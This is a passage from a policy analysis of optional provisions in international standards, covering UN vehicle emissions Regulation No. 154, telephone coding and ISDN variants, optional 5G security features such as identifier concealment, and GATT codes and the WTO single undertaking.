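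Even Australia, which accepts Level 2, also accepts Level 1A, so a European manufacturer can export there without meeting Level 2, the harmonised level. Under the terms view, a rule should reserve its main benefit for the strictest version. Regulation No. 154 formally does this, since Level 2 is the only level that parties must accept. But each country may also accept a lower level, and each time one does, manufacturers have less reason to choose Level 2.

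### A proposed fourth level

In September 2025 the drafters were working on text for another level, Level 1C, as part of a new version of the regulation, the 04 series. Its number places it with the regional levels. On 17 October they had two drafts of the new version. UNECE's *UN R154* (2025) included Level 1C and came from the Commission, OICA and the United Kingdom. The other draft left Level 1C out, and UNECE lists its sponsors as the same three plus Japan.

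UNECE's *Next Actions on UNR154 (and UNR168)* records that the working documents for the forum's March 2026 session would use the shorter version, which excludes Level 1C. Japan was named on only one of the drafts. It may have objected, or it may have needed more time, since it was still reviewing the text closely. The same plan scheduled a review of the "applicable Level" for a first supplement to the 04 series, so the question of levels may come back.

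The 04 series updates the regional limits and aligns the regulation with Euro 7, the EU's next set of emission rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists changes including a count of smaller particles, a new limit on fuel vapour, minimum battery durability and a cold-weather range test for electric cars. UNECE's *UN R154*, a battery draft for this version, still has Levels 1A, 1B and 2. A related draft on fuel monitoring would require cars to preserve their lifetime fuel and energy records from January 2030, but only at Levels 1A and 2.

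OICA was already proposing changes to the 04 series by 19 March 2026, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 154*. The EU published a new text of the regulation in its Official Journal on 26 June (United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 154* (2026)). The new text's entry into force is still to come or not yet known.

### India takes the test without the levels

India is adopting the test too, although it is outside the 1958 Agreement and can't use Regulation No. 154 to gain mutual recognition. In December 2025 the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Draft AIS 175* (2025) set out how India would adopt it, with public comments due by 14 January 2026.

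The Indian committee started from the sixth amendment of GTR No. 15 and drew heavily on the text of Regulation No. 154. It added checks on cars already in use, taken from EU law, and idling tests from an existing Indian standard. The on-road test came from another Indian committee, which had worked from a draft GTR. The document's abbreviations include low, medium and high phases for the most powerful class of car but no extra-high phase, which suggests that India will use three phases, as Japan does.

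India's version will therefore resemble Japan's in its driving pattern and the EU's in some of the surrounding checks. It is still much closer to both than a purely national test would have been. In 2015 India's representative told the forum that her country lacked the resources to join every working group. A finished text to adapt is useful to a government in that position, even without mutual recognition. But India was already following European rules on cars, so it might have adopted some European test anyway.

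### Attempts to limit options in general

While the forum was writing the layers into Regulation No. 154, some of its members were trying to reduce options elsewhere. OICA had already tried in December 2014, during the negotiations on Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement. Some UN Regulations contained "special provisions" that let countries depart from the uniform requirements, and OICA's *Proposal for amendments to draft Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement* (2014) would have recognised the existing provisions without making them a normal part of new regulations. Less than a year later, OICA supported the layered car test in principle, presumably because the realistic alternative was a regulation that only the EU would apply.

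The EU, Japan and the United States presented their joint paper on improving the 1998 Agreement in June 2015. UNECE's *Trilateral White Paper* (2015) records broad support, and the motorcycle makers' association welcomed the intention to clarify the use of options and move towards single requirements. In March 2016, however, the committee's chair said that options and "modules" (presumably parts of a rule that a country can adopt separately) might need more discussion. He suggested treating the paper as a "living document" so that the committee could adopt it and deal with options and modules later.

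The committee adopted it by consensus on 23 June 2016 as Special Resolution No. 2, with China, India and the United States among those voting. The first follow-up measures concerned transparency, the website, the running of meetings and the work plan. The forum's secretariat confirmed that countries didn't have to carry the resolution into national law, whereas they must consider doing so with a GTR. Everyone could agree to the resolution partly because it wasn't binding and left out the hardest question.

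OICA then tried to settle that question. *Proposal to amend Special Resolution 2* (2017), an early version of its proposal, sought to separate "options" (different pass marks) from "alternatives" (equivalent methods) and phase out the options. The committee deferred the matter in November 2016 and discussed or postponed it at each of its next five sessions, usually for lack of time. The last version, *SR2* (2018), defined "option" and "module" instead. It drew so many comments in June 2018 that the committee asked for another draft by November.

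GlobalAutoRegs doesn't list that draft among the informal documents for the November session, and the June version remained an informal document. The proposal seems to have lapsed without a vote. In the same year, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the group drafting Regulation No. 154 circulated two papers on "regional options", one in April and one in December.

Committees often blame a lack of time, but the distinction between alternatives and options was also hard to apply. The car test's three-phase and four-phase versions look like alternatives because they differ in method, but they aren't equivalent, since Car A passes one and fails the other, and Car B does the reverse. They aren't simply options either, because both cars face the same pass mark of 60. Before a committee could order countries to phase out options, it would have to decide which differences counted as options, and each country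 would have a reason to call its own an alternative.

### Did the layers bring the versions together?

The layers have brought some convergence. Europe and Japan now share a regulation and the first 15 kilometres of the driving pattern. In principle, a laboratory can work out both the European and the Japanese result from one drive if it collects the exhaust from each phase separately and the fuel and other conditions match. Japan's level has also gained particle limits. This is probably better than the alternative in 2015, which was for Japan to write its own rule, although even then Japan could have borrowed the common test from the GTR.

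The regional levels look permanent. They have no expiry date, and a party loses little by staying on one. The 2014 plan scheduled common limits for the stage that began in 2018, but the 2025 drafts still contained updates to separate regional limits. The March 2026 documents do not include Level 1C, but its sponsorship by the Commission, Britain and the industry shows that drafters still saw a new regional level as an acceptable way to deal with a difference.

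Level 2 also makes convergence harder. Because it combines the strictest requirements from every region, it gets harder to meet whenever any region tightens its rules. Suppose Europe's limit for a pollutant is 60 and Japan's is 50, so Level 2 requires 50. If Europe then lowers its limit to 30, Level 2 drops to 30 as well, and Japan's unchanged limit, which used to match Level 2, is now 20 units above it. Euro 7 could have this effect on the requirements it tightens. For the levels to merge, Japan would have to follow Europe's changes about as fast as Europe makes them, or both would have to agree on a common limit in advance, which the drafters of GTR No. 15 put off.

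## Telecommunications standards: national variants and optional security

When two phone networks encode speech differently, a call between them is badly distorted, so everyone on the call has a reason to want the difference removed. Differences in the emissions rule create no such pressure, because a car approved at Japan's level still drives well on a European road. The same is true of optional security features in 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, because a phone works just as well without them.

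### Two ways to encode a voice

A digital phone network measures the sound wave 8,000 times a second and sends each measurement as an eight-bit number, which allows only 256 values. If the values were evenly spaced, a quiet voice would use only a few of them and sound rough, so engineers put them closer together at low volume and further apart at high volume.

The ITU's Recommendation G.711, which dates from 1972, permits two ways of spacing them. North America and Japan use mu-law, and most other countries use A-law. For a signal of strength x, as a fraction of the maximum, the position on each scale is roughly

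mu-law: ln(1 + 255x) / ln 256

A-law: 87.6x / (1 + ln 87.6) if x is below 1/87.6, and otherwise (1 + ln(87.6x)) / (1 + ln 87.6).

A signal at half strength is encoded at 87 or 88% of full scale under either law. A signal at 1% of full strength is encoded at 23% of full scale under mu-law and 16% under A-law. Mu-law has finer steps for sounds below about 0.7% of full strength, and A-law has finer steps above that. Few listeners would care which law their network used, but equipment that decodes one as the other garbles the speech.

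G.711 also specifies which country handles conversion. Two countries with the same law use it on the lines between them. If their laws differ, the international line carries A-law, and the mu-law country converts the calls. An American operator therefore converts calls to and from Paris, but calls between New York and Tokyo need no conversion. The conversion takes little computation, since a 256-entry table is enough for each direction. It adds a little rounding error, and the equipment has to distinguish speech from data, because the conversion would corrupt a computer file.

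This option recorded a split that already existed. Bell's first digital lines carried calls in 1962 using an early form of mu-law, and European operators were developing their own system well before 1972. The recommendation still includes both laws, and converters at the border have made the difference almost harmless for half a century.

This good result for options depends on two conditions. First, the rule makes one side responsible for conversion (presumably the mu-law side because fewer countries used that law), so the parties don't have to negotiate it for each line. Second, a table can convert a code in one law into a nearly equivalent code in the other. Car emission limits don't meet this second condition, since no table can turn a car that meets a loose limit into one that meets a strict limit.

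### ISDN and its dialects

ISDN, the Integrated Services Digital Network, was a plan to carry phone calls, faxes and computer data over the same digital phone line. A basic line had two channels of 64,000 bits a second, each enough for one G.711 call, and a smaller channel for signalling, the messages a phone and the exchange use to set up and end calls. National versions differed mainly in their signalling.

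The CCITT, the ITU committee that wrote the ISDN recommendations, knew that countries would not build identical networks. Rutkowski (1984), in *Integrated Services Digital Network*, wrote that the rules would have to allow considerable flexibility because countries regulated telecommunications differently. In most countries, a government monopoly could decide what to build. In the United States, private companies built the networks, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where Rutkowski worked, could influence the design only indirectly. NTIA's *Integrated Services Digital Networks (ISDN)* (1983), a primer by US government engineers, said that several ISDNs could emerge in the United States from its many carriers and networks.

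In February 1982, European phone administrations reached a preliminary agreement on some basic features, and that June they asked the CCITT to speed up approval. The United States and some other countries thought this premature, and the CCITT did not approve it. Rutkowski also describes the CCITT's emphasis on interfaces in its 1981 definition of ISDN as a concession to American regulation.

The CCITT adopted its first full set of ISDN recommendations in 1984, but they left many details open. The international signalling standard reserved one set of codes for national use and another for the local network. France began commercial service in 1987, Japan in 1988 and Germany in 1989, each with its own version. The German version, 1TR6, began its call messages with a different byte from the international standard, so a phone built for one would ignore messages in the other. In the United States,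 the version depended on which company had made the local exchange, so two towns in the same state could use different versions.

Equipment makers had to write and test software for each version. *BRI variants and specifications*, a list from the equipment maker Dialogic, gives three separate specifications for the basic line alone: Euro-ISDN from December 1990, Japan's INS-Net 64 from March 1993 and France Telecom's VN6 from June 1994. The French specification came out more than three years after the European one, but the dates don't show how much the two still differed. Users had extra work too, since many North American customers had to enter the type of their local exchange and a long identification number from the phone company before their equipment would work.

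### How users and operators narrowed the choice

*North American ISDN Users' Forum Agreements on Integrated Services Digital Network* (1991), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the result of the international work as "one extensive standard with a tremendous variety of options and parameters". NIST considered this variety necessary to cover every possible need, but products from different makers would work together only if the makers all chose the same subset of options and parameters.

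The forum chose the subsets through two workshops. Customers such as banks, airlines and the US Air Force described what they wanted to do, such as see a caller's records when a call arrived. Equipment makers and phone companies then wrote a profile listing every specification the task required, an implementation agreement fixing the choices within each specification, and tests for checking that products conformed.

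The forum made separate choices for different types of equipment and line. It distinguished equipment where a call ends, such as a phone, from equipment that may pass the call on, such as an office switchboard. Each type could use a basic line or a larger one, which made four combinations. The first call-signalling agreements covered phones on basic lines and switchboards on larger lines.

The 1991 collection had 150 pages and included conformance tests for only two parts of the system. The 1994 edition from NIST had 351 pages, with tests for more parts, as well as profiles for uses such as secure voice mail and data conferencing. The growth shows both that the forum was making decisions and that there were many to make. The agreements were voluntary, and the forum offered no warranty that they were sufficient. Bellcore, the research company of the regional phone companies, addressed the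 same problem by publishing a common version called National ISDN, which the main exchange makers then supported.

European operators made a firmer commitment in a 1989 memorandum of understanding, promising to offer a minimum set of services with common signalling, Euro-ISDN, by the end of 1993. The signatories ran the networks, so they could carry out the promise themselves, whereas the American forum had to persuade others. Osmocom's *ISDN Specifications* (2022), a page from an open-source telecommunications project, records that Euro-ISDN made Germany's 1TR6 obsolete.

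Agreement on the public network didn't settle the standards for private company networks. In 1988 the European Commission had asked standards bodies to ensure that equipment from different makers would work together in and between private networks and the public one. Nine years later, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) was still working out which services every business user needed, in *Corporate telecommunication Networks (CN); Standardization analysis* (1997).

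ISDN's options reflected existing differences between countries and also added to them. Osmocom notes that national dialects were already common in the old phone networks, so they seemed normal at the time. American regulation and the number of American carriers also made a single design unlikely. But France and Germany had no old ISDN equipment to protect when they started, and both later accepted common signalling. If the European standard had been ready in 1987 rather than 1990, they might have started with it. Because the details stayed open for a few years, each country installed exchanges and sold phones that it then had to replace or support.

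Profiles and operators' commitments reduced the number of versions, but the remaining differences became less important mainly because customers moved to broadband internet connections. Convergence came too late to benefit many potential users.

### Five radio interfaces, then one

The ITU again tried to set a single worldwide standard for the third generation of mobile phones, under the name IMT-2000. In May 2000 it instead approved five radio interfaces, which are sets of rules for how a phone and a base station share the airwaves. It added a sixth, WiMAX, in 2007.

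The two most widely used were W-CDMA and CDMA2000. Both let many phones use the same frequencies at once by giving each transmission its own code. W-CDMA spread the signal over a channel 5 megahertz wide, while CDMA2000 normally used channels of 1.25 megahertz and a code rate inherited from the earlier American system. W-CDMA connected to the core network of GSM, the European second-generation system, and CDMA2000 to the American equivalent. An operator could therefore choose the one that matched its existing system and keep much of its network.

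The inclusion of both W-CDMA and CDMA2000 in the IMT-2000 family reflected an existing split between second-generation networks. A single interface would have forced one group of operators to replace far more equipment than the other, and some would probably have ignored it. China's TD-SCDMA is harder to explain this way because it had no second-generation network behind it. Its place in the family gave it international standing that it might otherwise have lacked, and so may have helped to create a new split. When China licensed third-generation services in January 2009, it gave each of its three operators a different interface.

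Phone makers dealt with the variety much as phone companies had dealt with the coding laws. They built phones that supported more than one interface, so the phone itself served as the gateway and its buyer paid for the extra parts.

The competing standards converged in the next generation. Verizon, the largest American operator using CDMA2000, announced in November 2007 that it would move to LTE, the successor that the W-CDMA side was developing. A year later Qualcomm, the chipmaker behind CDMA2000, stopped work on that standard's successor. China Mobile adopted a form of LTE, and the main WiMAX operator in the United States switched to it. The operators needed new equipment anyway, and the technology with the most customers offered cheaper phones and easier roaming.

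The ITU didn't force this choice, since in 2012 it approved two interfaces for the fourth generation, LTE-Advanced and a descendant of WiMAX. Operators largely ignored the second. Options can therefore remain in a standard long after they stop dividing its users. This supports the insurance view, but convergence took about a decade and required a complete change of equipment. It also happened because each operator gained by joining the largest group, which isn't true of a government choosing an emission limit.

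Even LTE varied between countries, because they assigned it different radio frequencies. In March 2012 Apple sold an iPad in Australia as a "4G" device although it couldn't connect to the country's LTE network. Customers could discover the problem by turning the device on. The consumer regulator took Apple to court within two weeks, and Apple offered refunds and later paid a penalty of A$2.25 million.

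### Protection that operators may leave off

3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, writes the specifications for 5G. The specifications include many security features that equipment makers must build in but network operators need not switch on.

The clearest example is the encryption of the subscriber's permanent identity, a number stored on the SIM card. On 4G networks, phones sometimes send this number unencrypted, and anyone who intercepts it can track the subscriber's movements. A 5G phone can encrypt the number with a public key from the subscriber's own operator, so that only the operator can read it. The country and network codes stay readable because other networks need them to route the message. The encrypted version is called the Subscription Concealed Identifier, or SUCI.

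The number is concealed only if the equipment supports concealment, the operator switches it on, the SIM holds the necessary information, and the operator chooses a real encryption scheme. The specification permits a "null scheme", which returns the number unchanged and, according to 3GPP's *C.2 Null-scheme*, "provides no privacy protection". A phone uses the null scheme if the operator has selected it or hasn't supplied a key, so operators have to opt in to concealment.

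Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026) tested these settings on a laboratory network for the NIST paper *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*. The phone connected to the network with every setting. When concealment was off, or on with the null scheme, they could read the subscriber's number in the phone's first message. With real encryption, they saw only a long string of meaningless characters.

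Another feature, integrity protection for user data, lets the phone and the network detect whether someone has altered the data sent between them. Encryption alone hides data but does not reliably reveal changes. 4G had no integrity protection for user data because its designers worried about the load on devices. In 5G, phones and base stations must support it, but operators decide whether to use it.

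### Why the designers left them optional

CSRIC's *Report on Review and Recommendations on Optional Security Features in 3GPP Standards* (2020), from a council that advises the FCC, gives several reasons for making some security features optional. Some features suit only certain networks. Operators may protect the same traffic in another way. Export laws restrict some encryption, and new features have to fit into existing networks. Some countries also insist on deciding for themselves whether to support a protection and on being able to turn it off.

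The last reason is the insurance argument again. These countries might not have accepted a standard with compulsory encryption, and the experience with ISDN and third-generation phones showed how valuable one worldwide standard is. But CSRIC doesn't name the countries or show that any of them would have left 3GPP. Most of the report's working group also came from operators, equipment makers and their trade associations, and had an interest in keeping encryption optional.

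The council's comparison of the two generations shows that 5G tightened some requirements. Protection for signalling between operators whose customers roam on each other's networks was optional in 4G and became mandatory in 5G. Integrity protection for signalling was mandatory in both. Concealment, like integrity protection for user data, did not exist in 4G and is optional in 5G, so even an option that only half the operators use is an improvement.

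Requiring every product to support a feature also makes it easier to adopt later, since an operator can switch it on without waiting for a new generation of phones. This resembles the mandatory algorithm that RFC 1958 recommends, but every 5G phone must also support a setting with no encryption. *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (2025) reports that products for the links inside operators' networks must support null encryption too, and contrasts them with WireGuard, a program for secure connections that deliberately offers only one configuration.

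Delay may be a weaker reason than it was for leaving out optional security. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) used 20,000 test messages to measure delays between a phone and the core network. Integrity protection alone was not measurably faster than integrity protection with encryption. An operator that has accepted the delay from integrity protection therefore has little reason to leave out encryption for the sake of speed.

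### What the measurements found

An outsider can't tell just by making calls on a network which protections it uses. In *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) connected a phone to testing software that decodes its signalling, and tested three Chinese operators' networks in Beijing. They ran the test three times a day for three days, with about 30 registrations, 20 text messages and five calls each time. This table sorts their results by whether the standard requires operators to use each protection.

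| Protection | Use by operators | Operators using it, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of signalling with the core network | Required | 3 |
| Integrity of signalling with the base station | Required | 3 |
| New temporary identity after registration | Required | 3 |
| New temporary identity after answering a notice of incoming traffic | Required | 0 |
| Encryption of the full first message, once keys exist | Required | 1 |
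| Encryption of signalling with the base station | Optional | 3 |
| Encryption of signalling with the core network | Optional | 1 |
| Encryption of user data | Optional | 1 |
| Integrity of user data | Optional | 0 |
| Concealment of the permanent identity | Optional | 0 |

The operators used the required protections in 10 of 15 possible cases and the optional ones in 5 of 15. Making a protection compulsory seems to help but didn't guarantee use. The rows also aren't fully independent. The two operators that left the first message unencrypted had also switched off encryption of signalling with the core network, so one decision may explain both.

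*European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) also found poor results at the two operators it examined. Phones sent their permanent identities unprotected, and user data was encrypted in some places but not in others. Both operators ran non-standalone 5G, which combines new 5G radio equipment with an older 4G core. A 4G core can't handle concealed identities, so the identities were exposed mainly because the operators hadn't yet built a network that offers concealment, rather than because they had declined the option.

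Standalone networks, which have a 5G core, have done better more recently. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of four private networks that a large operator ran in a Spanish city, three of them standalone and one non-standalone. Concealment was on in the standalone networks, though the paper's table gives only the best result of the three, and off in the non-standalone one. Encryption of signalling with the base station was off in all four. The Beijing operators had made the opposite choices from the standalone networks, with this encryption on and concealment off. Both groups followed the same standard, and their customers had no easy way to know which protections were on.

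In the most recent study, *5G-Shark*, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026) tested two operators with standalone networks and found that subscribers' permanent identities were concealed in every case but one, which involved an old SIM card. They conclude that operators are closing the gap that earlier studies reported. But some networks changed subscribers' temporary identities so predictably that an observer could link the old one to the new one, which partly defeats the purpose of concealing the permanent identity. The stronger ways of generating temporary identities are also optional.

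These studies cover very few networks. *5G StandAlone December 2025* (2025), from GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers, counted at least 89 operators with public standalone services. The Beijing study and the 2026 study tested five between them, or about 6%, and the researchers presumably chose networks they could easily reach. The improvement between 2022 and 2026 may also be a difference between countries rather than a change over time, since nobody seems to have retested the three operators in Beijing.

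### Advice instead of rules

American authorities have mostly recommended these protections without requiring them. In its December 2020 report on non-standalone networks, CSRIC advised against new regulation and left many of the choices to operators. Communications Daily covered the advice under the headline *Most 5G Security Features Should Be Options, CSRIC Recommends* (2020). A second CSRIC report, which the FCC dates to 10 March 2021, was firmer about concealment. According to Bartock and colleagues, it recommended that operators use concealment with real encryption, except when an unknown phone makes an emergency call. In March 2026, Bartock and colleagues still described concealment as optional for operators.

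The EU's 2020 "toolbox" for 5G security recommends that governments make sure operators apply the security measures in the standards, but it isn't binding either. A national regulator could go further and, for example, make concealment a condition of an operator's licence, without any change to the 3GPP specification.

In *5G Is Smart, Now Let's Make It Secure* (2022), former FCC officials Wheeler and Simpson argued for moving away from voluntary measures. Their main reason, as Government Technology's *New Network, New Risks* reports, was that one provider's carelessness can put other networks at risk. This is a good argument for requiring operators to protect the connections between them. It is a weaker argument for requiring concealment, since an operator that leaves it off mostly exposes its own subscribers. A better argument for requiring concealment is that subscribers can't tell when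 it is off, and so can't choose a more careful operator.

Nie and colleagues asked 3GPP to make concealment and the integrity of user data mandatory. That would apply everywhere at once, but it would need the agreement of the countries that, according to CSRIC, want to be able to turn protections off. If a protection isn't compulsory when operators first build a network, it may also have to wait for the next one. CSRIC thought that adding protection to existing 4G messages would break important functions and that changing working 4G networks was impractical. For many 4G weaknesses, its remedy was to move to standalone 5G.

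### Why a missing protection goes unnoticed

If two networks are incompatible, a call fails or sounds wrong, and both callers complain. The operators lose money until they fix the problem, and an engineer can confirm the repair with another call. If a security protection is missing, the call still goes through. If someone exploits the gap, the subscriber may never find out, and one who finds out will struggle to show that the operator's settings were to blame. The operator pays for the protection, but most of the benefit goes to people who don't know whether they have it.

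The Beijing results fit this explanation surprisingly well. All three operators used integrity protection for signalling, which was compulsory. A phone checks the integrity of the message that sets up secure signalling and will not complete the connection if the check fails. Renewing a phone's temporary identity was also compulsory, but none of the three did it each time the standard required. A phone doesn't refuse service when that renewal is overdue.

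Optional protections are easier to neglect when customers cannot see them, but operators do not always neglect them. All three Beijing operators encrypted signalling with the base station, although this was optional and customers could not see it. The two standalone operators tested in 2026 had switched on concealment, even though calls worked without it. Some operators evidently follow good advice or fear being embarrassed by a published study. New core networks may also come with concealment ready to use.

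Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a quick solution. ISDN users knew that their equipment didn't work everywhere, but the differences lasted for years because each country had already paid for its own version. The two coding laws have lasted even longer because a cheap converter removed most of the reason to choose between them. Visible failures create steady pressure for a fix, but the parties can respond with a gateway instead of a common rule.

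Gateways can also hide a missing protection. Engineers solved the compatibility problem by letting every phone fall back to a weaker standard. When a 5G phone can't find a 5G signal, it switches to 4G so that its owner can keep talking. Concealment doesn't work on 4G, so the subscriber loses that protection while the phone appears to work normally.

Some missing protections also have explanations unrelated to visibility. Concealment needs a suitable SIM card, and replacing millions of cards takes money and time. The only failure in the 2026 tests involved an old card. In some countries, the government may prefer that operators leave a protection off. The studies measured what operators did but not why, so they can't distinguish these reasons from neglect.

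Lasierra and colleagues suggest that phones warn users when a network asks for the subscriber's identity in clear text. Customers would then learn that their operator does not conceal identities, and would soon complain. If phones instead refused to connect to such networks, operators would have to switch concealment on, but their subscribers would have no service until they did.

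## Trade agreements: optional codes, the single package and the return of opt-in deals

Trade agreements are a good test of the terms view because governments that accept an option can put those that decline it at a disadvantage. An exporter notices at once when a foreign government charges it a duty that rivals in another country don't pay, whereas a phone subscriber may never learn that an operator has left out an optional protection.

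### The Tokyo Round codes

GATT members spent the first decades of the agreement cutting tariffs. In the Tokyo Round, from 1973 to 1979, they turned to other ways a government can keep out foreign goods, such as awkward product standards or slow import licensing. They negotiated nine separate agreements, known as codes, on technical standards, subsidies, anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices), customs valuation (how officials value goods when charging tariffs), import licences, government procurement, civil aircraft, beef, and dairy products. Each GATT member could choose which codes, if any, to sign.

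The negotiators chose separate treaties partly because they doubted they could amend the GATT. An amendment needed two thirds of the members, and most members were developing countries, many of which used these barriers to protect young industries. Kolligs (1990), in *The United States Law of Countervailing Duties and Federal Agency Procurement*, adds that the US Congress wanted a way to deny the benefits to free riders.

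The table shows how many governments had accepted seven of the codes by 1 June 1995, based on the country-by-country list in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*. It counts the European Economic Community and its member states as one. It includes the United States in every count, although the country had by then left five of the codes because WTO agreements had replaced them.

| Code | Governments accepting | Of these, in Africa, Asia (except Japan) and Latin America |
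|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | 31 | 16 |
| Customs valuation | 31 | 14 |
| Import licensing | 27 | 11 |
| Anti-dumping | 25 | 9 |
| Subsidies | 24 | 12 |
| Government procurement | 12 | 3 |
| Civil aircraft | 10 | 1 |

More than 90 of the GATT's 128 members were in these regions or the Pacific islands, but only 26 of those members had accepted any of the seven codes. The 26 were mostly the larger or more industrial economies, such as Brazil, India and South Korea. No country in sub-Saharan Africa had fully accepted the codes on standards, subsidies or anti-dumping. Countries that joined often qualified their acceptance. Nine of the 14 acceptances of the valuation code from these regions came with a reservation, condition or declaration.

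On the insurance view, we would expect hesitant countries to join gradually as they gained experience. Some did, but after fifteen years most poorer members had still not joined any code. They could follow the discussions as observers, which may have made joining seem less urgent.

### Whether non-signers could claim the benefits

Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the GATT, a member that gives an advantage to a product from any country must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from every other member. Countries that hadn't signed a code could therefore argue that signers owed them its benefits. The members seemed to agree in November 1979, when they adopted GATT's *Action by the Contracting Parties on the Multilateral Trade Negotiations* (1979). This decision noted that the codes did not affect the existing rights of non-signers,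 "including those derived from Article I".

The United States nevertheless reserved some important benefits mainly for signers. The most disputed one concerned countervailing duties, which an importing country charges to cancel out a foreign subsidy. The GATT allows such a duty only if the subsidised imports cause or threaten material injury to domestic producers. The United States was exempt from this injury test because its 1897 law on these duties was older than the GATT. Other governments had wanted for years to end the exemption, and in the subsidies code the United States accepted the test in return for tighter limits on subsidies.

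Suppose two countries each subsidize their shoemakers by 5% of the price of a shoe, and American shoemakers are doing well. If only one of the countries has signed the code, the United States can't charge a duty to offset that country's subsidy, because it can't show injury. It doesn't have to show injury for the other country, so it charges an extra 5% on that country's shoes. According to Kolligs, 77 American countervailing duty orders were in force in December 1989, many of them against countries with no right to the injury test, including eight against Argentina and six against Thailand.

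US rules barred 54 federal agencies from buying goods covered by the procurement code from most countries that had not joined it. This shut out 56 of the 99 GATT members at the time.

Kolligs argues that both practices broke Article I, which covers the method of levying duties as well as their size. In Kolligs's view, the exemption for old laws didn't allow the United States to give the test to some members and refuse it to others. The American case was stronger on procurement, because the GATT largely lets governments favour domestic suppliers when they buy for their own use, and requires only "fair and equitable treatment" of foreign ones. Hufbauer, a former US Treasury official whom Kolligs quotes, saw nothing inherently equitable about a country selling to foreign governments while its own agencies bought only at home. Kolligs replies that the "fair and equitable treatment" clause probably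 applies only to state trading companies, so it can't excuse discrimination by ordinary government departments.

A GATT panel came close to ruling on the question in a case about Brazilian shoes. Brazil, which had signed the subsidies code, complained that when the United States cancelled a duty for lack of injury, it automatically backdated the refund for some developing countries' duty-free goods but not for Brazil's shoes. In January 1992 the panel found that this violated Article I (Raghavan, 1992). It held that Article I covered the rules for countervailing duties, and that a country couldn't justify worse treatment under one procedure by pointing to better treatment under another. India asked the panel to also consider the rights of non-signers under the 1979 decision, but the panel declined because Brazil hadn't raised the issue. The panel's reasoning helped the non-signers, but they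 never got the ruling they wanted.

Countries that had not signed a code also had fewer places to bring a dispute. According to the WTO's collection of GATT disputes, each code had its own dispute procedure, which only its signers could use.

Withholding the injury test may have persuaded a few countries to sign the subsidies code. The anti-dumping code is a useful comparison because it dealt with a similar kind of duty, but signing it brought no such reward. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, five countries (Chile, Indonesia, Israel, the Philippines and Uruguay) accepted the subsidies code but not the anti-dumping code. Only Mexico and Singapore did the reverse, and Mexico had already obtained the injury test through a separate deal with Washington in 1985. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the terms view. They also show its limits, since most poor countries exported too few subsidised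 goods to the United States for the threat to matter.

### One package for everyone

By the mid-1980s many members thought the system had become too complicated. Countries had different obligations, and the codes sometimes conflicted with the GATT or with each other. *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) traces how these complaints contributed to the next negotiation, the Uruguay Round, which ministers launched at Punta del Este in 1986.

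The ministers agreed that the launch, conduct and outcome of the round would be "parts of a single undertaking". The phrase could mean only that negotiators would settle all the subjects together, so that a country losing on textiles could gain on agriculture. By the end of the round it meant that every member had to accept every result. Patel (2003), in *Single Undertaking*, argues that the meaning changed without real consent from developing countries. But Patterson and Patterson, writing before the round finished, already read the 1986 text as all or nothing, so the wording was at least ambiguous from the start.

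Negotiators could have chosen a different design. In 1990 the European Community proposed a new trade organisation that would administer the GATT and its side agreements but have no trade rules of its own. Canada made a similar proposal. Such an organisation could have administered optional codes as easily as compulsory ones. Cornford (2004), in *Variable Geometry for the WTO*, records that negotiators considered a structure with several tiers of membership and rejected it.

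The WTO opened on 1 January 1995. Its members had to accept the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property, together with a common system for settling disputes. The old codes on standards, subsidies, anti-dumping, customs valuation and import licensing became compulsory in revised form. By 1 August 1995 the WTO had 100 members, so subsidy rules that two dozen governments had accepted now applied to most of world trade.

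The old GATT expired at the end of 1995, so a country that rejected the package would soon have lost its existing rights. The WTO's wide membership is therefore poor evidence that countries will accept a demanding uniform text, because they accepted this one when refusing it would have meant losing guaranteed access to the largest markets.

Four agreements stayed optional, in Annex 4 of the WTO treaty. The beef and dairy agreements ended in 1997, leaving those on government procurement and civil aircraft. Under the procurement agreement, which is exclusive, parties open their government contracts to one another. Each party lists the agencies and purchases it will open, so the optional agreement itself contains options. Adlung and Mamdouh report that it covered 47 WTO members by late 2016, 28 of them EU states.

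Members also kept some choice within the compulsory agreements. Every member had to join the services agreement, but each wrote its own list of the markets it would open. Adlung and Mamdouh describe most of these commitments as very shallow.

### What the package cost

Making a rule compulsory doesn't give a country the customs officers or laboratories to apply it. In 1999 the World Bank economists Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated that a developing country might need about $150 million to carry out just three of the agreements, on customs valuation, intellectual property, and food, animal and plant health. That was more than a year's development budget in many of the poorest countries. The agreements gave these countries extra time, but the deadlines mostly reflected what negotiators could agree on rather than how long the work would take.

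Many governments therefore reached their deadlines unready. Several asked for more time on customs valuation in 2000. The least developed countries were to apply most of the intellectual property rules by 2006, but WTO members have extended that date three times, most recently to July 2034. Governments that were unready generally kept the same obligations on paper and applied them late or partially, rather than leaving the WTO or openly rejecting the rules. As a result, the package removed less divergence than the list of members suggests.

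Patel describes the resentment that followed. Developing countries had accepted costly new rules, notably on intellectual property, in exchange for often non-binding promises on market access and technical help. The head of the UN's trade and development body said he didn't oppose single undertakings, but warned that another could end with "one side" getting 90 per cent. The economist Gerald Helleiner wanted to drop the single undertaking and let countries join or leave particular agreements. Another economist, Jagdish Bhagwati, thought common rules for all members were a considerable achievement, with exceptions reduced largely to extra time for developing countries.

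Julio Lacarte Muro of Uruguay, who chaired one of the Uruguay Round's negotiating groups, argued that the single package let developing countries offset a concession in one area with a gain in another. This is a serious argument for small countries, which have little to offer in a negotiation on a single subject. But it holds only if they can block the whole package until they get something in return.

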